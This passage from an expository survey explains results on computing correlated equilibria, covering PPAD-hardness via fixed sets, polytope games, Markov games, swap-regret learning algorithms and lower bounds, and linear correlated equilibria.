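- If w is 0.985 or more, the points in the undamped copy are either both 1/2 or equal to 1 − w and w, which are within 0.015 of the fixed points 0 and 1.

In both cases, some copy contains a point that f barely moves.

For a general map, suppose the weights stay fixed as α shrinks towards 0. The damped map then barely moves any point, so in the limit each point is an average of the points themselves. A point that lies farthest in a given direction can only be an average of points that are equally far in that direction. If the chain can get from any point to any other, all the points must coincide. Since the displacements average to zero for every α, the displacement at the common limit is also zero, so the limit is a fixed point.

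An algorithm can use only finitely many scales, so the actual proof tracks how the chain spreads out over the k points of the fixed set. To find a point that f moves by less than δ, it compares a long run of the chain with a much shorter one:

1. **The long run.** On average, each jump shifts the position by α times a displacement. A run of about 64/(δα) jumps would leave the cube if the displacements pointed consistently in one direction, so they nearly cancel on average.
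2. **The short run.** After far fewer than 1/α jumps, the chain is still near its starting point. Each jump keeps the average position almost the same, so the chain could get far away only by scattering. But scattering would increase the overall spread of the points, and the stationary distribution keeps this spread constant.
3. **The comparison.** Entropy measures the uncertainty about where the chain ends. It never falls as the run gets longer, and with k points it cannot exceed log k. The long run at one scale serves as the short run at the next, so with r scales there is one at which the long run adds at most (log k)/r to the entropy. At that scale, the long run's possible end points are nearly as close together as the short run's.

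At the chosen scale, the end points are close together, so their displacements are nearly equal. Those displacements also nearly cancel, so most of them must be small.

The number of scales grows only with log k, and the required accuracy is an inverse polynomial in the permitted number of points, but the polynomial's degree can be very large. With L = 1, δ = 0.1 and a limit of 1,000 points, the proof's formulas give 563,200 copies of the cube and an accuracy with about 4.4 million zeros after the decimal point. Each doubling of the limit adds about 400,000 zeros.

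The researchers had studied fixed sets for most of a year and proved hardness for sets of constant size in low dimensions. OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra supplied the argument that uses several scales, and the researchers then simplified it.

### Counting payoff queries

The same construction gives a lower bound that does not depend on any unproved assumption. An algorithm that can query payoff values at chosen points but cannot inspect the payoff formulas needs a number of queries exponential in d/log d to find a correlated equilibrium within the same limits on support and error. This holds even for randomised algorithms that succeed with probability two-thirds.

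This follows from the exponential lower bound for finding approximate fixed points. A map in d₀ dimensions becomes a game with about d₀ · log d₀ dimensions, because the number of copies is proportional to log d₀. Answering a payoff query takes at most one evaluation of f per copy, so an algorithm that needed few payoff queries would find a fixed point with few evaluations.

### From squares to linear inequalities

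The imitation game has nonlinear payoffs, while in Bayesian games and game trees each player's payoff is linear in their own strategy. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore extended their theorem to polytope games with multilinear payoffs. The description of such a game lists the inequalities that define each polytope and the terms of each payoff. Each term contains at most one coordinate from each player.

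Expanding the square shows which part has to change. In d dimensions,

−‖x − y‖² = (2/d) Σ xᵢyᵢ − ‖x‖² − ‖y‖².

The first term is already linear in each player's choice, and player 1 can ignore the last term because it depends only on y. The remaining problem is the term −‖x‖², which lowers player 1's utility when x has large coordinates.

The proof removes the curve by moving the square into the constraints. For each coordinate x, the player also chooses a number t, which must satisfy inequalities that keep it at or slightly above x². The player incurs a penalty proportional to t, and so chooses the smallest permitted t. A grid of permitted points would also remove the curve, but it would make the description longer. A longer description allows a larger support, which requires a smaller error and therefore a finer grid, and the finer grid lengthens the description again.

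An approximation of x² by 2ᵐ straight pieces would normally need about 2ᵐ inequalities. The proof achieves the same precision with about 2m, using extra variables w₁, …, wₘ:

- w₁ ≤ 2x and w₁ ≤ 2(1 − x);
- wⱼ ≤ 2wⱼ₋₁ and wⱼ ≤ 2(1 − wⱼ₋₁) for each later j;
- t ≥ x − w₁/4 − w₂/16 − … − wₘ/4ᵐ.

To make t small, the player sets each w as high as its two inequalities allow. Raising w₁ may lower the limit on w₂, but the loss is smaller than the gain because w₂ counts for only a quarter as much. For x = 3/8 and m = 2, the best choices are w₁ = 3/4 and w₂ = 1/2. These give t = 5/32, or about 0.156, compared with about 0.141 for x². With m = 10, the error is less than one four-millionth.

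The map f must also become multilinear. Anagnostides and colleagues replace it with a polynomial of constant degree and add players who imitate x. A term such as x₁² then becomes the product of two different players' copies of x₁. In a correlated equilibrium the copies might disagree, so player 1 also gets a large reward for matching them. The number of players does not grow with the size of the game, but the construction as written uses more than 2,000. The theorem therefore does not cover two-player polytope games.

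### The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture

The polytope theorem applies for any polynomial limit on the support. Finding a correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard with exponentially small errors, and it is also PPAD-hard with inverse-polynomial errors if the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is true.

The conjecture concerns generalized circuits, whose gates link variables with values between 0 and 1. In the version used here, each variable is an input to at most two gates. The conjecture states that, for some positive constants τ and γ, it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a fraction γ of the gates, each to within τ. If γ were 0.01, a solver could ignore any 100 gates in a circuit of 10,000.

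Rubinstein had already proved that the problem is hard for a constant τ when every gate must hold. Letting some gates fail could make it much easier, because a solver can break a troublesome cycle by dropping one of its gates. The circle of gates in the Kit and Lea example, for instance, has a solution in 0s and 1s if its NOT gate may fail. Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos use a bound on such deletions in their algorithms for larger failure fractions.

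The polytope theorem needs the conjecture because of how it measures error. Each gate becomes one coordinate of the polynomial map, and the distance between x and f(x) is averaged over all d coordinates, so it can be small even when a few gates are completely wrong. To guarantee that every gate is right, the distance must shrink in proportion to 1/d. The number of copies of the cube then grows at least as fast as d², and the error allowed in the equilibrium becomes exponentially small. If a fraction of the gates may fail, a constant distance is enough, the number of copies is logarithmic, and the allowed error is inverse-polynomial.

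The conjecture also has equivalent forms for other circuits. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) notes that circuits with simple gates are easier to use in hardness proofs, while a more expressive version helps show that a hardness result requires the conjecture. The original version, in *Can Almost Everybody be Almost Happy?*, posits a translation from End-of-Line that makes instances only slightly longer. *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017) explains that without such a theorem, researchers could not apply to Nash equilibrium a method that gives quasi-polynomial lower bounds for several other problems.

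OpenAI has announced a proof of the original version in a preprint dated 25 September 2026, which Panageas and colleagues cite as *The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture: a quasilinear reduction*. If human experts verify this proof, the second part of the polytope theorem will no longer need the extra condition.

### Is it really as hard as Nash?

Anagnostides and colleagues describe computing a correlated equilibrium as being as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. This is true in the sense of their theorems, but the comparison depends on the allowed error. For convex games whose payoffs are given by circuits, the results are:

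| Allowed error | Nash equilibrium | Correlated equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| **Constant** | PPAD-hard | Polynomial time, by learning algorithms |
| **Inverse-polynomial** | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard with a support limit fixed in advance |
| **Exponentially small** | PPAD-hard | PPAD-hard |

In the middle row, the limit d^C is fixed first, and the error d^(−c) depends on it. Unless PPAD problems are easy, the theorem therefore rules out any algorithm whose running time is polynomial in d and log(1/ε), as it is for the ellipsoid methods that solve monotone games. Such an algorithm's list of outcomes would stay below the same fixed power of d at every inverse-polynomial error. The theorem does not rule out an FPTAS, whose running time is polynomial in d and 1/ε, because its list of outcomes could grow as the error shrinks.

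For fixed sets, there is a simple FPTAS. It starts at any point and applies f repeatedly until it has about 1/ε points, which all get equal weight. Every point except the first is exactly the image of the one before it. The first is matched with the image of the last, which is at most 1 away, so the average error is at most ε. The exponent c in the hardness theorem for fixed sets must be at least C, because this method would stay within the limit for larger errors.

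This method does not produce an FPTAS for correlated equilibria. It finds sets that resemble cycles, and the four corners of the turning square show that a cycle need not correspond to any equilibrium of the imitation game.

When the error is exponentially small, the limit on the support makes no practical difference, because the construction can allow up to 2ⁿ outcomes, where n is the length of the original circuit. No polynomial-time algorithm can list that many.

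An algorithm might return a distribution that is easy to sample instead of a list of outcomes. Ellipsoid against hope, for example, returns a mixture of product distributions, which can cover exponentially many outcomes. A randomised reduction extends the hardness result to such outputs. If the distribution has at most K outcomes and the error is a suitable inverse power of K, then the average displacement in some copy of the cube is at most δ/4. In that copy, a random sample has a displacement above δ/2 with probability at most 1/2, so at least one of two independent samples has a displacement of at most δ/2 with probability at least 3/4. Testing both samples in every copy therefore usually finds an approximate fixed point. K can be exponentially large, but the error must then be exponentially small.

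The theorem also applies to lotteries over Nash equilibria. Every such lottery is a correlated equilibrium, so finding one is PPAD-hard under the same limits on support and error, even if the algorithm doesn't have to identify any single equilibrium in the lottery.

### Markov games with few players

A player can have exponentially many plans without the problem being hard. In a Markov game, the players see the current state and choose actions at the same time. Their actions determine their rewards and the probabilities of the next state. With twenty states and two actions in each, a player has about a million plans, even counting only those that ignore earlier play.

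Anagnostides, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Normal-Form Correlation in Markov Games*, give an FPTAS for correlated equilibria over complete plans when the number of players is fixed and the game has a fixed number of stages. With n players, S states, H stages and at most A actions per player, the algorithm takes about S · (AH/ε)^O(n) steps.

An example from the paper shows why the natural method fails. That method works backwards, finding a correlated equilibrium for each final state and using its average payoff as the value of reaching that state. In the example, Uma can stop and receive 5/4, or continue to a concert with Vic. If both choose Bach, Uma gets 2 and Vic gets 1. If both choose Stravinsky, Uma gets 1 and Vic gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing.

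Choosing between the two concerts with a fair coin is a correlated equilibrium of the second stage and gives Uma 3/2 on average, so by backward induction she should continue. But a mediator who recommends complete plans reveals the concert before she decides whether to continue. If her plan includes Stravinsky, she expects only 1 from continuing and does better to stop.

The algorithm avoids this problem by using constant-expectation correlated equilibria, in which each player's expected payoff from obeying is the same for every recommendation. The coin flip between the concerts does not qualify, because Uma expects 2 when she hears "Bach" and 1 when she hears "Stravinsky". It would qualify if Uma's payoff were the same at both concerts and Vic's were too. Every Nash equilibrium qualifies, so a constant-expectation correlated equilibrium always exists.

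For each state, starting with the last stage, the algorithm:

1. adds the value of the possible next states to the immediate rewards, which gives an ordinary payoff table;
2. tries every combination of constant payoffs on a grid, and solves a linear program for each until it finds a correlated equilibrium that fits;
3. records those payoffs as the value of the state.

With two players, ten stages and a total error of 0.1, the grid has steps of 0.01. Each state then requires at most 101² = 10,201 linear programs.

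The mediator draws the recommendations for different states independently and combines them into complete plans. A player who reads the whole plan therefore learns nothing about the others' actions in one state from the recommendations for another. The recommendation for a state may reveal something about the others' actions in that state, but it hardly changes the payoff from obeying, so the values computed in advance remain nearly correct after the player reads the plan. The output is one short table per state, although the distribution over complete plans may have exponentially many outcomes.

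The exponential dependence on the number of players seems unavoidable for this approach. If the mediator must draw recommendations independently across states, the problem is PPAD-hard for games with many players and only two stages, even when the allowed error is as large as a constant divided by the number of players. It is also PPAD-hard for three players and a constant number of states when the allowed error is exponentially small.

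Both results come from the difficulty of constant-expectation equilibria. Their defining condition multiplies an unknown payoff by unknown probabilities, so it is linear only if the algorithm guesses the payoff first. For two-player payoff tables, the proof adds a large term to each player's payoff that depends only on the opponent's action. This term does not change what either player gains by deviating, but the payoff from obeying can stay constant only if the recommendations reveal almost nothing about it. The researchers choose the terms so that any remaining correlation between the recommendations has almost no effect, which leaves a Nash equilibrium of a game whose equilibria are PPAD-hard to find.

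The algorithm also solves each state separately, which it can do only because every player sees the current state. Players in a Bayesian game do not see each other's types, so one type's best action depends on what the opponent's types do, and their best actions depend in turn on what the player's other types do. Anagnostides and colleagues leave open whether an FPTAS exists for game trees with hidden information, even with two players.

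## Learning correlated equilibria by repeated play

Players can also approach a correlated equilibrium by playing the game many times, each adjusting to past payoffs. They do not need to know each other's payoffs. For strategic-form correlated equilibria of Bayesian games and game trees, this gives a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed error, but not for errors that shrink as the game grows.

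### From regret to equilibrium

In each round, every player chooses a mixed strategy and then learns what each of their pure strategies would have earned on average against the others' choices. A player's external regret is how much more they would have earned per round, on average, by always playing the single strategy that was best in hindsight. Swap regret instead compares their actual play with the best fixed rule for replacing strategies, such as "play paper wherever I played rock".

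If two players cycle through rock, paper and scissors together, as in the earlier example of a coarse correlated equilibrium, they tie every round and neither has external regret. But either player could have won every round by playing paper instead of rock, scissors instead of paper and rock instead of scissors. With payoffs of 1 for a win, 1/2 for a tie and 0 for a loss, each player's swap regret is therefore 1/2 per round.

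If every player's swap regret is at most ε after T rounds, a mediator can turn the history of play into an ε-approximate correlated equilibrium. The mediator picks one of the T rounds at random and draws each player's recommendation independently from the mixed strategies of that round. If a player applies a replacement rule to the recommendations, their expected gain is the rule's average gain over the T rounds, which is at most their swap regret and so at most ε. By the same argument, low external regret gives an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium.

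### One learner for each strategy

Multiplicative weights, a standard algorithm for reducing external regret, plays each strategy with probability proportional to e^(ηR), where R is the strategy's total payoff so far and η is a small constant. With N pure strategies, 4 ln N/ε² rounds are enough to reduce external regret to ε. For the 59,049 plans of the ten-type game and ε = 0.1, that is about 4,400 rounds.

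Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed in 2007 how to build an algorithm for swap regret from such learners. The player runs one learner for each pure strategy, and learner j proposes a mixed strategy to play in place of j. The player then finds a distribution p that stays the same if one draws a strategy j from p and replaces it with a draw from learner j's proposal. As in ellipsoid against hope, p is a stationary distribution of a Markov chain. The player plays p, and learner j receives the round's payoffs multiplied by p(j).

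Because the replacement leaves p unchanged, the player's payoff equals the sum of the learners' payoffs. A replacement rule assigns one fixed strategy to each j, so its gain on j's share of play is at most learner j's external regret. The player's swap regret is therefore at most the sum of N external regrets.

The number of rounds grows with N because the evidence is divided among the learners, each of which receives only 1/N of it if the player spreads play evenly. The total is then about N ln N/ε² rounds, ignoring constant factors. This is 65 million rounds for 59,049 plans and ε = 0.1, and 7.7 trillion for twenty types at the same ε.

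Players need roughly N rounds if they must commit to a single pure strategy in each round. Blum and Mansour asked whether players could use fewer rounds by playing mixed strategies. *Fast swap regret minimization and applications to approximate correlated equilibria* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2023) and *From External to Swap Regret 2.0* (Dagan, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2023) independently showed that they can.

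### Learners at different speeds

Both groups use a small number d of ordinary learners and play each one's current mixed strategy with probability 1/d. Learner k keeps each mixed strategy for M^(k−1) rounds, then updates on the average payoffs from those rounds, and it restarts every M^k rounds. With M = 10 and d = 3, the learners update every 1, 10 and 100 rounds, and the whole process takes 1,000 rounds.

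Choose M so that an ordinary learner's external regret after M updates is at most δ. Divide the M^d rounds into blocks of length M^k, and let B(k) be the average payoff from playing the best fixed strategy in each block, chosen in hindsight. Dagan and colleagues bound the swap regret by comparing these averages:

- Learner k starts afresh with each block of length M^k, so it earns at least B(k) − δ on average.
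- It keeps the same mixed strategy throughout each block of length M^(k−1), so no replacement rule could raise its average payoff above B(k − 1).

A rule therefore gains at most B(k − 1) − B(k) + δ on learner k. When we average over the d learners, the intermediate terms cancel, so the average gain is at most (B(0) − B(d))/d + δ. Since payoffs lie between 0 and 1, this is at most 1/d + δ.

The number of strategies affects only M, which is proportional to ln N. With d = 2/ε and δ = ε/2, Peng and Rubinstein obtain a swap regret of at most ε after

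(16 ln N/ε²)^(2/ε) rounds.

The proof doesn't require listing the strategies, so it also works for infinite strategy sets, including those of convex games, as long as some learner has vanishing external regret. Dagan and colleagues use it to prove that approximate correlated equilibria exist in some infinite games where this had been an open question.

When two players have N actions each and the allowed error is fixed, a randomised version needs to look up about N payoffs, times a power of log N, from a table with N² cells. Finding an approximate Nash equilibrium can require looking up nearly the whole table. Peng and Rubinstein describe this as the first such separation between correlated and Nash equilibria.

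### A PTAS for Bayesian games and game trees

In a Bayesian game with m types and A actions per player, ln N is m · ln A, so for any fixed ε the number of rounds is polynomial in the number of types. Each round must also be fast, so a learner cannot keep a separate weight for each of 59,049 plans.

Multiplicative weights avoids the list because a plan's payoff is a sum over types, so its weight is a product over types. The learner can therefore draw an action for each type independently, with probability proportional to e^(ηR), where R is now that action's total contribution to the player's payoff at that type. Thirty numbers describe the whole distribution. Peng and Rubinstein prove that a learner can also sample efficiently from the corresponding distribution in a game tree. Dagan and colleagues instead use existing external-regret algorithms for trees, such as counterfactual regret minimisation.

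The result is a PTAS for strategic-form correlated equilibrium in Bayesian games and for normal-form correlated equilibrium in game trees. It answers Fujii's question for constant errors, a case many researchers had expected to be intractable. The algorithm is not an FPTAS, because 1/ε appears in the exponent of the running time.

To produce a recommendation, the mediator picks a round, then picks one of the d learners for each player and draws that player's plan from the learner's distribution. If the mediator instead averaged the learners' probabilities and then drew each type's action independently, a complete plan would reveal different information, which would change what players could gain by disobeying.

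*The complexity of approximate (coarse) correlated equilibrium for incomplete information games* (Peng and Rubinstein, 2024) removes the dependence on the number of types for Bayesian games. Its algorithm runs a separate copy of multiplicative weights for each type, at every speed. A replacement rule may depend on the whole plan, but within a block it cannot give any type more than that type's best fixed action would. The proof therefore applies to each type separately, with A in place of N, and limits every type's gain to ε, not just the player's average gain.

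The table gives the number of rounds for three actions per type. The first method's figures leave out constant factors, and the other figures use the constants in the formula above.

| Allowed error | One learner per plan, 10 types | Different speeds, 10 types | One learner per plan, 100 types | Different speeds, 100 types | Separate weights for each type, any number of types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
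| **1/2** | 2.6 million | 2.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.3 × 10⁵⁰ | 2.4 × 10¹⁵ | 24 million |
| **1/4** | 10 million | 3.9 × 10²⁷ | 9.1 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.9 × 10³⁵ | 3.9 × 10¹⁹ |
| **1/10** | 65 million | 7.9 × 10⁸⁴ | 5.7 × 10⁵¹ | 7.9 × 10¹⁰⁴ | 7.9 × 10⁶⁴ |

With ten types, Blum and Mansour's method has the best guarantee at all three errors. It is impractical with a hundred types, where the newer guarantees are practical only for very large errors. Dagan and colleagues note that running learners at different speeds improves on Blum and Mansour's method only when ε is well above (log log N)/(log N).

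### Why small errors take exponentially many rounds

An exponential dependence on 1/ε is unavoidable when there are enough strategies. Peng and Rubinstein proved that an adversary can keep average swap regret at least a constant divided by log T until the number of rounds T is nearly as large as N. Dagan and colleagues proved a similar bound with a different adversary.

The adversary divides time into nested intervals. With eight rounds, these are rounds 1–8, the halves 1–4 and 5–8, the four quarters, and the eight single rounds. Each interval has its own strategy. In every round, the adversary randomly picks one of the intervals containing that round, favouring shorter ones, and gives that interval's strategy a reward of 1 and all others 0. In round 3, for example, the strategies for 1–8, 1–4, 3–4 and 3 receive the reward of 1 with probabilities 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

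A learner who plays the strategy for rounds 1–8 during the first four rounds will regret not having played the strategy for rounds 1–4, which yields a payoff twice as often. But the learner could undo this regret by continuing to play the strategy for rounds 1–8. In rounds 5–8 it still yields 0.1 on average, while the strategy for rounds 1–4 yields nothing, so over all eight rounds the learner would have gained nothing by switching to the strategy for rounds 1–4.

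To prevent this, the adversary gives each interval two strategies. It starts by rewarding one and, halfway through the interval, tosses a coin to decide whether to switch to the other. If it switches, the first strategy is never rewarded again, and the learner cannot make up for having played it. Playing the single-round strategies does not help either. Each has a record of only one round, so a rule can replace it with whichever strategy was rewarded in that round.

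This adversary does not work directly in a game tree because payoffs there must be linear in the learner's sequence-form strategy, so similar plans earn similar payoffs. Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues overcame this obstacle in *A Lower Bound on Swap Regret in Extensive-Form Games* (2024), and Anagnostides and colleagues include the proof in their 2026 paper.

In their game tree, the learner first names an interval length. The adversary then picks a position from 1 to n, and the learner answers plus or minus. A plan consists of a length and a list of n signs. The adversary represents each strategy from the earlier construction by its interval's length and a random list of signs. If the plan has the right length, the learner earns the proportion of signs that match minus the proportion that differ. Otherwise, the learner earns 0.

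Two random lists agree in about half their positions, so each earns almost nothing against the other. Moderately long lists therefore allow exponentially many strategies that behave almost like separate rows of a payoff table. The learner cannot match a list before the adversary has used it. Lists for intervals of the same length come in a fixed order, so a plan that resembles several of them can later profit only from the last one.

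Anagnostides and colleagues conclude that, for trees with d final positions, the number of rounds needed is exponential in the smaller of d^(1/14) and ε^(−1/6), up to constant factors. The two are equal when ε = d^(−3/7). The bound grows slowly at first, since d^(1/14) is only 10 for a tree with 10¹⁴ final positions.

The theorem needs no unproved assumption and holds even if the learner has unlimited computing power, because the obstacle is the learner's lack of information about future payoffs. The adversary draws the whole sequence of payoffs in advance, without reacting to the learner. Therefore, no learning algorithm can guarantee inverse-polynomial swap regret in polynomially many rounds against every opponent in a game tree.

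An algorithm that reads the full description of a game does not face this uncertainty. It might still find a correlated equilibrium of a game tree in polynomial time, since the PPAD-hardness results for polytope games do not settle that case. The theorem also leaves open whether players could converge faster if they all followed an agreed learning algorithm, since none of them would face an adversary. For payoff tables, Peng and Rubinstein cite algorithms of this kind whose average swap regret shrinks as N/T, up to logarithmic factors, rather than √(N/T). The theorem does not directly cover Bayesian games either, because each player in them moves only once, while the learner in the hard tree moves both before and after the adversary picks a position.

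### Coarse correlated equilibria in game trees

Coarse correlated equilibria require only low external regret. For a fixed error, learners can find one in a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of information sets, |I|. Peng and Rubinstein proved in 2024 that polynomial-time learners cannot do much better in three-player game trees. For some constant error, such learners need at least 2^((log |I|)^(1−o(1))) rounds, unless every problem in PPAD has a quasi-polynomial algorithm. An earlier bound had about the square root of log |I| in the exponent and assumed the stronger exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD.

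The proof uses the fact that T rounds of independent learning produce a mixture of only T product distributions. The hard game tree repeats a two-player Bayesian game many times. Players can work out from the early repetitions which product distribution the mediator drew. After that, the recommendations are nearly independent, so some repetition must yield an approximate Nash equilibrium of the Bayesian game. By Rubinstein's theorem, finding such an equilibrium is PPAD-hard even with constant error.

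Repetition could also create unwanted equilibria, in which players accept low payoffs now because others threaten to punish them later. A third player, the Kibitzer, prevents this. In each repetition, the Kibitzer picks one of the two original players and a type, and tries to outperform that player at that type. Since the Kibitzer and the chosen player are scored relative to each other, threats about later rounds no longer deter deviations. The Kibitzer also looks for any single type that could gain by deviating, because Rubinstein's theorem limits the gain of every type.

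Unlike the bound for swap regret, this bound holds only if the players' computing time is limited. Players with unlimited computing power who knew the game could compute a Nash equilibrium and play it from the first round.

### Learning without being exploited

Low swap regret also protects a learner from a strategic opponent. Suppose the opponent commits to one mixed strategy and the learner plays a best reply, with ties broken in the opponent's favour. The most the opponent can then earn is the Stackelberg value. In Chicken it is 3, because a driver who commits to racing on makes the other swerve.

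Against some standard learners with low external regret, an opponent can earn more by changing strategy over time. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues recount a result that a seller in an auction can take the entire surplus from a buyer who uses such a learner. In games given as tables, vanishing swap regret is necessary and sufficient for a learner to limit every opponent, whatever its payoffs, to at most the Stackelberg value in the long run.

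Swap regret has several definitions in two-player polytope games, and Arunachaleswaran and colleagues looked for the one that preserves this equivalence. Let Z be the average over all rounds of the matrices xₜyₜᵀ, where xₜ and yₜ are the vectors the two players choose in round t. Payoffs are linear in each player's choice, so both players' average payoffs depend only on Z. In the ten-type game, Z has 30 × 30 = 900 entries.

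One can usually write Z in many ways as a weighted average of matrices xyᵀ. Each way gives a weighted average of what the learner would gain by replacing each x with a best reply to its y. The profile swap regret is the smallest of these averages.

The linked plans of Gil and Hana show how profile swap regret differs from ordinary swap regret. Hana can tell from her plan where Gil is, so if they play the four linked combinations equally often, her swap regret over plans is 1/2. But Z is the same as if both had tossed independent coins in every round. Hana can gain nothing against a fair coin, so her profile swap regret is 0.

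The equivalence has a short proof. If the profile swap regret is 0, Z is an average of matrices xyᵀ in which x is a best reply to y. The opponent earns at most the Stackelberg value from each of these matrices, and therefore on average. Conversely, suppose an opponent can drive the learner to a Z outside the set of such averages. The set is convex, so a hyperplane separates Z from it. This hyperplane defines payoffs for which the opponent earns more than the Stackelberg value at Z.

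This result assumes the learner sees the opponent's strategies. A learner who sees only their own possible payoffs needs a stronger condition, low polytope swap regret, to be safe in every game that could have produced those payoffs.

Computing the profile swap regret of a given history is NP-hard, even in Bayesian games. Nevertheless, Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found a polynomial-time learner whose total profile swap regret over T rounds grows only in proportion to √T. It relies on Blackwell's approachability theorem, by which a learner can steer an average into a convex set if every action by the opponent has some reply that lands in the set. Here, a best reply always lands in the set. The usual algorithm must test whether a matrix belongs to the set, which is hard, so they use a weaker test instead. In a d-dimensional game, an opponent's total gain over the Stackelberg value is at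 most of order √(dT), so the average gain per round shrinks to zero.

If both players use such learners, Z approaches a profile correlated equilibrium. For each player, there is then a mediator who would produce Z and whose recommendations that player would obey. But the two players may need different mediators. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues give a game with a profile correlated equilibrium that no single mediator can implement.

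## Weaker correlated equilibria that can be computed

A correlated equilibrium must withstand every rule by which a player could replace recommended strategies. A Φ-equilibrium only has to withstand the rules in a chosen set Φ. If x is the combination of recommended strategies and uᵢ is player i's payoff, the condition is that for every player i and every rule φ in that player's set,

E[uᵢ(φ(xᵢ), x₋ᵢ)] ≤ E[uᵢ(x)],

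where E is the average over the mediator's draws. An ε-approximate Φ-equilibrium allows a gain of up to ε. The main choices of Φ, from smallest to largest, are:

- **Constant rules**, which replace every recommendation with the same strategy. These give the coarse correlated equilibria.
- **Linear rules**, which replace x with Bx + b for some matrix B and vector b. These give the linear correlated equilibria.
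- **Polynomial rules** of some fixed degree.
- **All rules**, which give the correlated equilibria.

In a game given as a payoff table, linear rules are as powerful as arbitrary ones, because a linear map can send each corner of a simplex to any strategy. They are weaker when plans are the corners of a square or another polytope. For example, Hana's rule "play OO instead of FF, and leave other plans alone" is not linear, because a linear map that followed it would have to send the centre of her square to two different points.

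### Linear rules in a Bayesian game

In the game with ten types and three actions, a linear rule computes the action probabilities for type t from the thirty coordinates of the recommended plan. Suppose the new probability of action b is a constant plus the sum of c(r, a, b) · x(r, a) over all types r and actions a. Some coefficients may be negative, but we can always rewrite the rule without negative ones:

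1. Add the constant to all three coefficients of one type. This is equivalent because that type's coordinates add up to 1.
2. For each type r, subtract the smallest of the three coefficients c(r, a, b) from all three. The ten subtracted amounts add up to the probability of b under the plan in which every type takes the action with its smallest coefficient, so their total cannot be negative. Add this total to the coefficients of one type.
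3. The new probabilities add up to 1 for every plan. For each type r, the sum of c(r, a, b) over b must therefore be the same for all three actions a. Call this sum λ(r). The ten values of λ(r) also add up to 1.

To follow the rule, a player of type t picks a type r with probability λ(r), looks up the action a that the plan gives r, and plays b with probability c(r, a, b)/λ(r). A player can cheat in the same way in a communication equilibrium, by reporting a false type, hearing the recommendation for that type, and then perhaps playing something else. Daskalakis, Farina and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Learning and Computation of Linear Correlated Equilibrium in General Convex Games*, credit Fujii with the corresponding result for learning, which is that his "untruthful swap regret" is equivalent to the regret for linear rules in Bayesian games.

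In a communication equilibrium, the mediator can wait for everyone's reports before choosing any actions, whereas in a linear correlated equilibrium, the mediator draws complete plans in advance, so the recommendation for one player's type cannot depend on another player's type. The linear correlated equilibria of a Bayesian game are therefore the communication equilibria that are also lotteries over plans.

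In the earlier examples, Quin's highest expected payoff is 3/8 in either kind of equilibrium, because a thief can always look up the customer's recommendation. Sam and Tess can win every time in a communication equilibrium, but at most 3/4 of the time in a linear correlated equilibrium.

Finding one linear correlated equilibrium takes polynomial time, but finding the best one is NP-hard, by the same graph-colouring argument as for strategic-form equilibria. A small linear program finds the best communication equilibrium, so a mediator who can collect reports has little reason to prefer a linear correlated equilibrium.

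### Searching over linear rules

Ellipsoid against hope needs about seven billion weights for the ten-type game when applied to complete plans and arbitrary rules. With linear rules, it needs only one 30 × 30 matrix per player, or 1,800 numbers in total. The constant b is unnecessary here because the matrix can include its effect.

In *Polynomial-Time Computation of Exact Φ-Equilibria in Polyhedral Games*, Farina and Pipis describe the search for a linear correlated equilibrium as a zero-sum game between a Correlator and a Deviator. The Correlator picks a distribution over combinations of plans, and the Deviator picks a linear rule for each player and receives the sum of the players' gains from deviating. A linear correlated equilibrium is a strategy for the Correlator that keeps the Deviator's payoff at or below zero.

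The ellipsoid method searches for rules that would give the Deviator a positive payoff against every combination of plans, but no such rules exist. For each proposed set of rules, the algorithm must find a combination of plans with a total gain of zero or less. It does not need the combination with the lowest total, which Farina and Pipis proved is NP-hard to find in general.

It uses fixed points to find a suitable combination. A linear rule φ that maps a strategy set into itself has a fixed point, a strategy x with φ(x) = x, which a linear program can find. If each player independently plays a fixed point of their own rule, applying the rules doesn't change any player's average strategy, so the total gain is 0. In the original algorithm for games with few strategies per player, these fixed points are the stationary distributions of the Markov chains.

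Suppose the proposed rule for Hana makes type 1 do the opposite of type 2's recommendation and type 2 copy type 1's. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities that types 1 and 2 choose football, the rule sends (q₁, q₂) to (1 − q₂, q₁), which is a quarter turn of the square. It changes all four of her plans but does not move the centre, (1/2, 1/2).

The algorithm then replaces the fixed point with a single plan. It cannot try all the plans in a large game, but by Carathéodory's theorem any point of a d-dimensional polytope is a weighted average of at most d + 1 corners, which the algorithm can find in polynomial time. Hana's fixed point is halfway between FF and OO. Suppose Gil goes to the football and his own rule changes nothing. In the game where Hana's first type wants to meet him and her second type wants to avoid him, her rule lowers her expected payoff by 1/2 if her plan is FF and raises it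 by 1/2 if her plan is OO. The algorithm picks FF, and the inequality for Gil at the football and Hana playing FF excludes the proposed pair of rules.

The result is an exact linear correlated equilibrium with at most as many combinations of plans as there are matrix entries, here 1,800. The method works for any number of players if the algorithm can compute expected payoffs when the players randomise independently. The algorithm must also be able to test efficiently whether a linear rule is valid, meaning that it keeps every strategy inside the strategy set. Such tests exist for Bayesian games and for game trees with perfect recall.

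This was the first polynomial-time algorithm for exact linear correlated equilibria in game trees. Huang and von Stengel had found one in 2008 for extensive-form correlated equilibria, in which the mediator reveals each recommended move only when the player reaches the point where it applies. Extensive-form correlated equilibrium is a weaker requirement, which every linear correlated equilibrium meets.

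### When a valid rule is hard to recognise

Daskalakis and colleagues prove that an algorithm can need exponentially many queries to test whether a linear rule is valid if it can only check whether individual points belong to the convex set. Their example uses the rule that replaces x with −x. This rule maps a ball centered at the origin into itself, but if a small cap is sliced off the ball, the rule sends points on the opposite side into the missing cap. A ball in d dimensions has room for exponentially many separate caps, and the algorithm can detect the missing one only by querying a point inside it.

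Their algorithm avoids the test. Given any linear rule φ, valid or not, it finds the point p in the strategy set that minimizes the distance from p to φ(p). If the distance is 0, p is a fixed point, which is enough for the search. Otherwise, let u be the direction from p to φ(p). The rule then moves every point of the set some distance in direction u, so it sends the point already farthest in that direction outside the set and cannot be valid.

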